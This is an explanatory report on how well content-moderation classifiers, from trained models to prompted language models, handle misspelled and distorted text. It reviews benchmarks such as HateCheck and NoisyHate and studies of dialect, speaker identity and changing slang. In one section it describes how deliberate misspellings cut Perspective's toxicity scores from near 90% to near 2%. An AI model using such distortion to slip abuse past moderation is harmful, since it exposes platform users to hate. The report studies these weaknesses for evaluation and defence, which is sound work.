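# Robustness of language-model content moderation to noisy text across model generations

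## Moderation classifiers, noisy text and the meaning of robustness

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a platform break its rules. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes many of these decisions. A moderation classifier is software that takes a text and returns a label, such as "hateful" or "harmless", or a score that the platform converts into a label by choosing a threshold. Developers often test classifiers on fairly clean text, but real posts contain typing errors, dropped letters, missing punctuation and deliberately distorted words. Robustness to noisy text is the degree to which a classifier stays accurate as this noise increases.

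The question matters more now that platforms use large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, as classifiers. Providers release new versions of these models every few months. A new version can get better at classifying clean text without becoming more robust to noisy text, such as text with messy spelling.

### Four kinds of classifier

The traditional kind of moderation classifier is a model trained on posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Training on thousands of these examples adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model learns what hateful posts tend to look like, but it is not given the rule that the labellers applied. Willner (2026) writes in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that people therefore have to relabel the data when a platform changes its policy, which has historically taken weeks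 or months. Willner co-founded a company that sells the alternative, but this mechanism is not much disputed.

A prompted classifier is a general language model that receives the rule and the post in its prompt and answers with a label. It isn't trained for that particular task, and changing the policy means editing the prompt. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 TikTok comments in a study of hate speech, and the model returned a valid answer for every one, with no refusals. In an earlier filtering step, the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct processed 277,902 comments in about 33 minutes, using roughly six dollars' worth of computing. Some systems fall between these two kinds. CoPE, the model behind Willner's company, takes its policy from the prompt, but its developers trained it specifically to apply written policies.

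A moderation endpoint is a provider's dedicated service that scores text for harm, typically with one score for each category, such as hate or violence. OpenAI's omni-moderation model is an example. The developer sends the text without writing a prompt, and the provider defines the categories.

The fourth kind, the activation probe, classifies a text using the language model's internal state rather than its answer. This state consists of long lists of numbers that the model computes, layer after layer, as it processes the text. The probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, trained to separate harmful from harmless texts using those numbers. It takes little extra computation if the language model is processing the text anyway, but typing errors can disturb the internal state as well as the answer.

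### Platforms hand moderation to language models

In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). The systems would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. The company said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the technology as large language models. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

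By June 2026, language models at Meta had taken over roughly half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and the company was aiming for more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarised Financial Times reporting. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. When a platform changes models in a running moderation system, it is useful to know how the two compare on messy text. Meta's language models learned from human reviewers' past decisions and work alongside older filtering and classifying algorithms, according to employees cited in Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

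Meta and its employees disagree about whether the new system is better. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a company statement that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations. Employees had told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Both accounts could be true, because errors can fall on average while rising for some groups of posts. The two percentages come from internal tests, and Infobae (2026), in *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error*, found no description of what those tests counted as an error or which languages they covered. The two averages also cannot show whether the remaining mistakes are concentrated in misspelled posts.

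The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, is examining the use of language models in moderation more broadly. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the March plans but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results. On 1 October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a public consultation intended to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The consultation covers six topics, including how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when to route a case to a person, and how to test and audit the systems. None of the six mentions misspelled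 or distorted text, although the item on testing could cover it. The submission from CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors online antisemitism, likewise focuses on context and uneven enforcement.

### How a misspelled word reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. The model receives these numbers rather than the letters of each word. The vocabulary comes from character sequences that occur often in a large body of text, so a common word usually has its own token, while a rarer word is split into several shorter pieces, or subwords. Common tokens appear in far more contexts during training than rare ones.

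One wrong letter can change how a word is split into tokens. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally a single token. With a third "s" typed by mistake, it becomes "ass" and "sembly", and the second is a fragment that a model may have learned little about. The first could also mislead a moderation classifier, because it is a vulgar word. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those which keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to errors such as "doctro" for "doctor", while those with smaller pieces split a word more consistently whether or not it contains an error. *KOMBO* (2026) found a similar pattern in Korean. As the rate of typing errors rose from 0% to 40% in steps of five points, models with larger token units proved highly vulnerable, while those working with characters or parts of characters declined gradually.

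In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that replacing single characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words at the same rate of corruption. Deleting a word removes only that word's tokens, whereas changing a letter makes the tokeniser split the surrounding word afresh. Human readers would probably find the deleted words more disruptive.

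An odd split does not necessarily do serious harm. Tao and colleagues also found that removing a content word changed a model's representation of the text more than respelling one did, when both disturbed the tokens equally. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that language models often handle unusual splits well. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, lost only about 3% on each of two tasks when given Chinese text cut into single characters. But every character in that experiment was still correct, whereas a typing error both breaks up the token and removes some of the evidence about which word the writer meant.

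### What counts as noise

In classifier testing, noise means accidental or deliberate changes to the surface of a text that should leave its meaning readable. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines errors in individual letters, informal spelling, and the loss of punctuation and capitals. The strength of the noise is usually given as the noise level p, the probability that any given word is altered. Ryu and colleagues regard p = 0.3 as closest to what users write, partly because an earlier count found that about a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling. They treat p = 1 as an upper bound that real posts do not reach.

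The same p can mean quite different amounts of damage. In their material, p = 0.3 altered 16% of tokens when the noise affected only punctuation and capitals, 25–29% with letter errors or informal spelling, and 47% with all three combined. Other researchers, such as Tao and colleagues, apply the probability to each character. If every character has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has no errors with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so about 41% of such words contain an error. Noise levels from two studies therefore can't be compared without checking how the noise was generated in each.

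Random noise falls anywhere in a post, mostly on words that have little bearing on the label, whereas someone trying to get a post past a filter chooses where to distort it. Tao and colleagues draw a related distinction between naturally occurring noise and adversarial changes, which researchers craft against one target model and which affect different models differently by design. Testing with random noise estimates a classifier's average behaviour on careless writing. A good result is only weak evidence of robustness to deliberate distortion, where the writer looks for the classifier's weak points and the only real limit is that other people must still be able to read the post.

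Several other difficulties resemble noise but are better treated separately. If an edit deletes the word "not", the correct label may change, and the classifier's answer should then change too. Tests with artificial noise rely on the correct label staying the same. Ryu and colleagues wrote their rules never to add, remove or reorder content words, but they did not have people check the altered passages.

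Writing in dialect is not an error, and Ryu and colleagues deliberately left dialect grammar out of their noise. They cite earlier work in which classifiers flagged African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other text, and they did not want to repeat that harm by treating a stigmatised variety of English as corrupted text.

A classifier could handle typing errors very well and still be poor at judging posts whose meaning depends on context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, words that members of the insulted group use among themselves. Even when such a post is spelled perfectly, the right decision depends on who is speaking and why. Implicit hate, which works through stereotype or allusion, raises a similar problem. In *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, Vergani (2026) summarises a review of 56 studies, of which only 30.4%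 fully addressed implicit hate.

### The basic measures

A moderation classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it labels harmless, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on harmful texts and its accuracy on harmless texts.

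One figure is not enough to describe robustness. For example, suppose a classifier labels 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts, first as written and then with noise added.

| | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged, of 100 | 90 | 66 |
| Harmless posts passed, of 100 | 90 | 94 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 34% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6% |

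The number of hateful posts the classifier misses rises from 10 to 34, but accuracy falls by only ten points. The noise makes the classifier more likely to pass any post, so it also stops flagging a few harmless ones, which offsets part of the loss in accuracy.

Here balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy, since the two groups are the same size. On a platform they are not. Take 10,000 posts of which 100 are hateful, and keep the same two error rates. On clean text the classifier gets 90 + 8,910 posts right, or 90%. On noisy text it gets 66 + 9,306 right, or 93.7%. Plain accuracy has gone up while the number of missed hateful posts has more than tripled. Balanced accuracy still falls from 90% to 80%, so it is the safer summary when harmful posts are rare, though it too hides which kind of error has grown. (Some researchers use mutual information instead, a measure of how much the classifier's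 label reveals about the true one.)

Platforms' own figures need the same care. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter was removed incorrectly. Because nearly all content is harmless, this figure is close to a false positive rate for the whole platform. But most of that content is easy to classify correctly, whereas research test sets usually include harmless posts that resemble hateful ones. An error rate of 0.1% on 100 billion pieces of content would still mean 100 million incorrect removals. The figure also doesn't cover harmful posts that stayed up.

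The label flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes between the clean and the noisy version. In the invented example it is at least 14%, because 24 hateful posts and 4 harmless ones lose their flag. The 4 harmless posts had been flagged wrongly, so those flips corrected their labels. The flip rate therefore measures stability rather than correctness, as Ryu and colleagues stress about their own use of it. Its practical advantage is that it can be calculated without knowing the true labels.

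Their experiment also shows why the direction of errors has to be measured, since noise may not always make a model miss things. They asked four language models whether a passage supported one of two people, or neither, as the answer to a question that invited a stereotype. With letter errors at p = 0.3, Gemma-4-12B changed 1.2% of its decisions and the older Llama-3.1-8B changed 10.7%. Llama switched from "neither" to naming a person 240 times and in the opposite direction only twice. These switches to naming a person resemble false alarms, the reverse of the invented example, although the task is not hate-speech moderation and the study did not verify the decisions on clean text.

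### A high level and a small loss

Testing a classifier at several noise levels gives a curve of accuracy against noise level. The curve starts at the classifier's accuracy on clean text, and the drop from there is its loss under noise. People call a classifier "robust" when this loss is small and sometimes, more loosely, when its accuracy on noisy text is still high. A classifier can be robust in the first sense without being robust in the second. For example, one that passes every post as harmless has a flip rate of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50% at every noise level, so it has no loss. A classifier that falls from 95% to 85% has a much larger loss but is far more useful.

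Tao and colleagues separate the two with a formula. Write q(ε) for a model's score when a share ε of the characters or words is corrupted. They fit

q(ε) / q(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A),

where k is the rate of decay and 1 − A is the part of the score that noise does not touch. Dividing by q(0), the clean score, removes the level, so that k describes the loss alone. For nine models that convert sentences into numerical vectors, A was close to 1. When whole words went missing, k lay between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine. When characters changed, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. At ε = 0.1, a k of 1.5 leaves about 86% of the clean score, while the character-noise values leave between 57% and 42%.

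The scores measured agreement with people's judgements of sentence similarity, and the models were not moderation classifiers, but the contrast is still useful. If every model's score falls at the same rate as noise increases, the model that is best on clean text stays the best at any noise level, and a test on clean text is enough to rank them. Under character noise the rates differ, so the model that is best on clean text can fall behind another as noise increases.

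*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares Laya and Jev 1.13, two models that choose from a fixed set of decisions, on short messages in English and Portuguese, and finds that noise reverses their ranking or comes close to it. After fine-tuning (further training) on clean labelled examples, Laya was more accurate than Jev by 2.3 points on clean Portuguese and 1.2 points on clean English. On noisy text, Laya led by half a point at most, and under the heaviest mixture of noise in English, Jev led by 2.7 points. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which decisions noise would change. Among the decisions that changed, the median probability given to the original decision was 0.9999, and a confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy on clean messages did not do so on noisy ones. The clean-text results favour Laya, but whether it is the better choice depends on how people actually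 type.

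## 2017 to 2022: Trained classifiers and the first tests with misspelled text

In early 2017 Google and its offshoot Jigsaw, which builds tools against online abuse, released a web demonstration of Perspective, a moderation service that scores a comment's "toxicity" from 0% to 100%. A toxic comment is one rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The developers trained the model on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. The New York Times planned to run all its readers' comments through Perspective before its moderators saw them.

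Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration site, all with toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. They slightly changed the spelling or punctuation of the abusive words, keeping them recognisable to any reader, and the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. The researchers had no access to the model itself and found these changes by trying different ones and watching the score.

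In a second experiment, the researchers inserted "not" into the same phrases, so that most no longer insulted anyone, yet the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The score seems to have depended mainly on whether certain words were present, since it fell sharply when the model no longer recognised the word but barely changed when the rest of the sentence reversed its meaning.

The test showed that this kind of failure was possible, but nine phrases were too few to establish how often it would happen. Hosseini and colleagues chose changes intended to make the model fail, and they noted that Perspective was "somewhat robust" to random changes in toxic words. They also discussed training the model on misspelled words, although covering every variant of every word seemed impractical, and running a spell checker first, which could cause more false alarms.

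### Errors that people make and errors that programs make

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tried both remedies on systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. They also asked whether errors generated by a program (synthetic noise) are a good substitute for human mistakes (natural noise).

The natural noise came from errors recorded in Wikipedia's edit history and in the writing of language learners. The researchers listed the wrong forms found for each word, then substituted one wherever a listed word appeared in the test texts. This changed about 40% of the words in French and German and 51% in Czech. For the synthetic noise, a program swapped or scrambled letters within words, or replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard.

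They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. A system that builds each word's representation from its characters scored 34.8 on clean German, 14.0 with natural errors and 6.4 with keyboard typos. The typos affected every word and the natural errors fewer than half, so the higher score with natural errors doesn't mean they are easier to handle.

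Natural errors lowered Google Translate's German score from 38.7 to 18.6, and correcting the text with Google's spell checker raised it to 25.0, recovering about a third of the loss. For Czech, the correction lowered the score slightly. The checker often offered many possible forms of a Czech word, and the experiment always accepted the first.

Training on noisy text did more, but mostly for the kind of noise used in training. These are the BLEU scores for the character-based system on German:

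| Text used in training | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 3.0 | 33.6 | 14.5 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 34.6 |
| Mixture of all three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

A system trained on keyboard typos handled them almost perfectly but did no better than before on natural errors. Only training on a mixture of error types gave good results on everything, though it lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points. The high scores on natural errors call for some caution because the training and test texts drew on the same list of mistakes, so the system had already been trained on some of the misspellings in the test.

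Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German errors to see why synthetic noise had been such poor preparation. About a third came from spelling a word as it sounds and another third from leaving letters out, and their program produced neither kind. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports more success from training on a broader mixture of synthetic errors, which recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate test built from noisy online comments.

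The size of these losses probably doesn't carry over to moderation, because a translation system has to get every word right, while a classifier can often reach the correct label from the words that remain intact. The mismatch between kinds of noise is more likely to carry over, since training a classifier on one kind of error wouldn't necessarily help it handle another.

### A graded scale for hate speech

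Translation tests compare output against a human translation, while moderation tests need a reliable label for each post. People agree less about what counts as hate speech than about simpler questions, such as whether a text is positive or negative. If the labels are uncertain, some of a classifier's apparent errors reflect disagreement between annotators.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, addressed this problem with 50,070 comments, now known as the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They took 40% from Reddit, 40% from Twitter and 20% from YouTube. They oversampled comments that seemed likely to be hateful or supportive towards some group, so the corpus does not show how common hate speech is on those platforms. In August and September 2019, 11,143 people in the United States labelled the comments through Amazon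 Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers gave each person 26 comments and assigned each comment to four people, except for a reference set that many more people saw.

The annotators did not simply answer yes or no. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, list ten graded questions, on matters such as insult, humiliation, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, with a direct question about hate speech among them. A statistical model then combines the answers into one score per comment:

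log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that an annotator gives answer k to a question, and k−1 is the next milder answer. θ is the comment's hate score. The other terms describe how hard it is for a comment to receive severe answers on that question (δ), how reluctant the annotator is to give them (α), and how large the step is from one answer to the next (τ). If θ − δ − τ(k) equals 1, an annotator with α = 0 is about 2.7 times as likely to choose k as k−1, while an annotator with α = 1 is equally likely to choose either. The two can answer differently without either being careless, and the model accounts for this when estimating θ.

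Most classifiers return a yes or a no, so researchers must choose a cutoff on the scale. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, for a public release of 39,565 of the comments, gives approximate boundaries. A score above 0.5 counts as hate speech, a score below −1 as supportive speech or a reply opposing hate, and anything between as neutral or ambiguous. Researchers can label everything at or below 0.5 "no". They can instead drop the middle group, which leaves clearer cases and tends to make any classifier look better.

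The cutoff gives opposite labels to comments scoring 0.4 and 0.6, which are nearly equally hateful, and the same label to comments scoring 0.6 and 3. Noise that slightly weakens the evidence of hate is most likely to change a classifier's answer on comments near the cutoff, where people were also unsure. Two studies could therefore report different performance losses from the same noise simply because one kept more borderline comments.

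Kennedy and colleagues compared classifiers on the comments as collected, without added noise. Jigsaw's toxicity score had a correlation of 0.66 with the hate score, while the models that the team trained on the corpus reached about 0.84.

### HateCheck

For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote short texts whose correct label almost nobody would dispute and sorted them into 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

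| Class | Tests with hateful texts | Tests with harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | strong negative emotion; very negative description; dehumanisation; implicit derogation | – |
| Threats | direct threat; threat phrased as what ought to happen | – |
| Slurs | hateful use | words with another meaning; reclaimed slurs |
| Profanity | hateful use | harmless use |
| Pronouns | group named in an earlier clause; group named in an earlier sentence | – |
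| Negation | negated positive statement | negated hateful statement |
| Phrasing | question; opinion | – |
| Group names | – | neutral statement; positive statement |
| Replies to hate | – | quoting it; referring to it |
| Other targets | – | objects; individuals; groups such as professions |
| Spelling | swapped letters; missing letters; missing spaces; added spaces; digits or symbols for letters | – |

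Most of the texts come from templates, sentences with a gap such as "I live with two …". A program filled the gap with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Because only the group's name changes, the tests can also show whether a classifier protects some groups less well than others. The researchers generated 3,901 texts, 3,495 of them from 460 templates, and had five trained annotators check each one. They dropped every text on which the annotators agreed too little, along with others from the same templates, and kept 3,728.

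They then tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from Google that researchers commonly trained further for tasks like this one. One version learned from 24,783 labelled tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, the other from 99,996 collected by Founta and colleagues. The remaining two were commercial: Perspective, with a cut-off of 50% on its "identity attack" score, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. These are the percentages of hateful texts that each classifier flagged in the five spelling tests:

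| Spelling test | Texts | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 133 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 140 | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Missing spaces | 141 | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces | 173 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits or symbols | 173 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

Across the five tests combined, the two BERT classifiers caught 57% and 47% of the hateful texts, Perspective caught 76% and SiftNinja caught 13%. On the thirteen other hateful tests, the figures were about 83%, 73%, 95% and 7%. Detection was therefore roughly 26 points lower on the unusually spelled texts for both BERT classifiers and 19 points lower for Perspective, while SiftNinja missed nearly everything in both groups. These gaps are approximate because the misspelled texts are not compared with correctly spelled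 versions of the same sentences.

The two BERT classifiers have the same architecture but were trained on different tweets. Misspellings reduced their accuracy by about the same amount, and one stayed roughly ten points above the other on both clean and misspelled text. The training data seems to have affected overall accuracy more than the loss from misspellings, though two classifiers are weak evidence for a general rule.

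Perspective did well on misspelled hate but also over-flagged, classifying only 48% of HateCheck's harmless texts correctly. Its balanced accuracy across the full test suite was about 69%. It was right on 3.8% of negated hateful statements, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Hosseini and colleagues had found the same weakness almost four years earlier.

The spelling tests cannot measure this trade-off directly, because every text in them is hateful and HateCheck has no test for harmless posts with typing errors. A classifier that flagged anything with odd spelling would score 100% on all five spelling tests. HateCheck also tests each kind of noise at only one level, so it can show that a classifier has a weakness but not how quickly accuracy falls as noise increases. Röttger and colleagues warn more generally that a good score shows only the absence of one particular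 weakness.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages. It adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin because some changes designed for the Latin alphabet have no equivalent in other scripts.

### Misspellings from real posts

HateCheck's misspellings, like most of Belinkov and Bisk's, came from researchers' ideas about how people distort words. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested how realistic such ideas were. They used three existing programs to alter the letters of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for the altered versions in 34 million comments on news sites. Of the versions from the most realistic program, 7.1% appeared at least once, compared with less than 0.3% for each of the other two.

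A second check used only five very common offensive words and counted a version as real if at least 50 people on Reddit had used it. The best of the three programs reached 51.6% on this check, and the others reached 3.2% and zero. Le and colleagues' own method reached 55.7% on the news comments and 82.4% on Reddit. It collects misspellings from real posts, so one would expect it to do better, but the programs' low figures do not depend on that comparison.

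Synthetic changes can also damage the meaning. Le and colleagues give the example of "dumb" becoming "dub", a different word. If "dumb" was the only insult in the post, the original label may no longer be right, so careless synthetic noise can make a classifier look worse than it is.

Two members of that team later helped build a benchmark from human misspellings. For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) took modified toxic words from real online writing and had people verify them. They found that these misspellings differ in character from those in earlier, program-generated datasets. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how classifiers handle the distortions hostile writers use. It is less useful for studying ordinary careless typing, which affects harmless words too. A researcher who wants the same post at eleven levels of noise also still has to generate the noise.

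### The tests in 2026

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running only until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the closure as a problem for research that used Perspective as a measuring instrument. Once the service is offline, nobody will be able to repeat the experiments of 2017 and 2020 on it or check how much it had improved.

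The test materials have stayed useful longer than the classifiers. Researchers still run HateCheck, including on models released in 2026, and its fixed set of sentences lets them compare model generations on identical text. But the sentences have been public for about six years, so a recent language model's training data may include them and their labels.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is still available for download, and papers such as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) still cite it. It has an advantage over HateCheck and NoisyHate for measuring accuracy at many noise levels, because it contains thousands of real comments, hateful and harmless, to which researchers can add as much noise as they need. However, people labeled the original comments, so the labels may not match how people would interpret the same comments with heavy noise.

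## 2023 to 2025: Prompted language models and tests beyond spelling

By 2023, researchers could ask a chat model whether a post was hateful instead of training a classifier on labelled posts. Chat models such as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, had been trained to follow written instructions, so researchers needed labelled posts only to check the answers.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, list the weaknesses of the older approach. Labels are expensive and carry the annotators' biases, and a classifier trained on one kind of text often does badly on another. Their prompts show how easily a prompted classifier can switch definitions. One prompt asks for toxic sentences, and another for hate speech, meaning abuse that targets people for belonging to a group. Both give "You are stupid" as an example,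 which counts as toxic in the first prompt but not as hate speech in the second.

The wording of the prompt thereby becomes part of the classifier, and a change in wording can change the results.

### An early measurement of GPT-3.5

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland, 2024) tested three models in September and October 2023 by asking them whether each text in HateCheck was hateful, yes or no. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of the hateful texts and correctly labelled 73% of the harmless ones as not hateful, a balanced accuracy of about 85%. Perspective's balanced accuracy on the same test suite was about 69% in 2020. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 caught nearly every hateful text but correctly labelled only 46% of the harmless ones, and Falcon, another small open model, did worse than guessing.

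When a model gave a warning about offensive content instead of an answer, Kumarage and colleagues counted the response as "hateful". This rule probably raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on hateful texts and lowered it on harmless ones, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Those posts were among the ones that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 most often misclassified.

The team expected longer prompts to help, but GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 89% to 84% with added context and to 80% with instructions to reason in steps. The kind of error changed too. With the added context, GPT-3.5 caught 85% of the hateful texts and passed 82% of the harmless ones. The model is now outdated, but these results are a good reason to use the same prompt when comparing two models.

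HateCheck varies the spelling in only five of its 29 tests. Over the next two years, researchers looked at other ways in which a classifier's input can change:

| What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| The apparent speaker | The message |
| The year of the post, or one word replaced by a newer one | The labelling task and, for the new words, the meaning of the sentence |
| The number, share and position of harmful sentences in a long input | The sentences themselves |
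| The written form of toxic words in Chinese | The meaning, and the rest of the sentence |
| The source of the posts, from research datasets to a random sample | The classifiers |

### Who is speaking

*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's label for a post depends on who seems to have written it. The researchers used two kinds of marker for five linguistic identities: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean. An explicit marker names the speaker before the post, as in "The Indian person said", without changing the post itself. An implicit marker rewrites the post in the speaker's dialect. Compared with the labels for unmarked posts, dialect generally flipped more labels than naming the speaker did.

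The first version of the study, by Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), started from 3,000 posts, of which 600 were hateful, and made 15,000 marked copies of each kind. Four models labelled them in May and June 2024. These are percentages, with the flips averaged over the five identities:

| Model | Accuracy, unmarked posts | Labels flipped, speaker named | Labels flipped, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
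| Llama-3-8B | 95 | 18.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 96 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 99 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

The two Llama models were almost equally accurate on unmarked posts, but naming the speaker flipped more than five times as many labels in the smaller model. Dialect also flipped fewer labels in the larger Llama, though the difference was much smaller. GPT-4-turbo flipped fewer than half as many labels as GPT-3.5-turbo on dialect, but it was also far more accurate to begin with.

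Some of the flips may be due to quotation rather than the speaker's identity. "The Indian person said" turns the post into a quotation, and a model may treat quoted hate differently from hate in the writer's own voice. The study had no neutral version, such as "A person said", to measure this. But quotation can't explain all the flips, because the same phrase flipped 12% of Llama-3-8B's labels when the speaker was Singaporean and 24% when the speaker was African American.

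The dialect versions have a different problem because Llama-3-8B wrote them. In 372 cases (2.5%), it returned a refusal instead of a rewritten post. It also sometimes changed the content. In the British version of one post, wanting to shoot children became wanting to give them a "bashing", and the label changed from hateful to not hateful, which the milder wording may have caused. Malik and colleagues, who are native speakers of the dialects, checked random samples and judged that the meaning had survived, so changes in content probably explain only some of the label changes.

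A newer benchmark, *DIA-HARM* (2026), produces dialect with rules drawn from linguistics, covers 50 varieties of English and tests 16 detectors of disinformation. It measures performance with F1, which is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful texts flagged, FP the number of harmless texts flagged and FN the number of harmful texts missed. On human-written texts, dialect lowered F1 by 1.4–3.6%. That looks much milder than flip rates of around 10%, but a flip rate also counts corrected labels, which raise F1. The best trained detector reached an F1 of 96.6%, against 78.3% for the best prompted one.

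### Language that changes over time

Words can gain a hateful meaning without a change in spelling. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) give the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. They tested 20 models, including prompted models, trained classifiers, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

In Di Bonaventura and colleagues' first experiment, the models labelled Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset of online attacks in Singapore. The researchers calculated F1 separately for hateful and harmless posts in each year, then averaged the results (the average over the two classes is called macro-F1). GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.71. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over the period, from 0.76 to 0.60 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.38 for mT0-large, an open model. The researchers suggest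 that the models rely too much on older meanings of words.

A simpler explanation for much of this fall is that hateful posts seem to have become rarer in this dataset. F1 for a class goes down when that class becomes rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. One of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled every post harmless. The F1 of such a classifier on harmless posts depends only on the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores imply that about 50% of the posts from 2017 were hateful, compared with about 29% of those from 2022.

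Those shares make it possible to calculate the error rates from the F1 scores. GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. For mT0-large, which the researchers use to illustrate the decline, both error rates were nearly the same in 2022 as in 2017. So there is little sign that newer hateful posts were harder to catch, at least for these two models.

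The second experiment controls the change more tightly. It uses 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaces one word with a term that appeared between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". The meaning doesn't change, so the label shouldn't either. GPT-3.5-turbo flipped 14.9% of its labels and GPT-4o flipped 9.4%. Perspective flipped only 2.9% and had the highest macro-F1, at 0.71 compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flipped none because it gave every sentence the same label.

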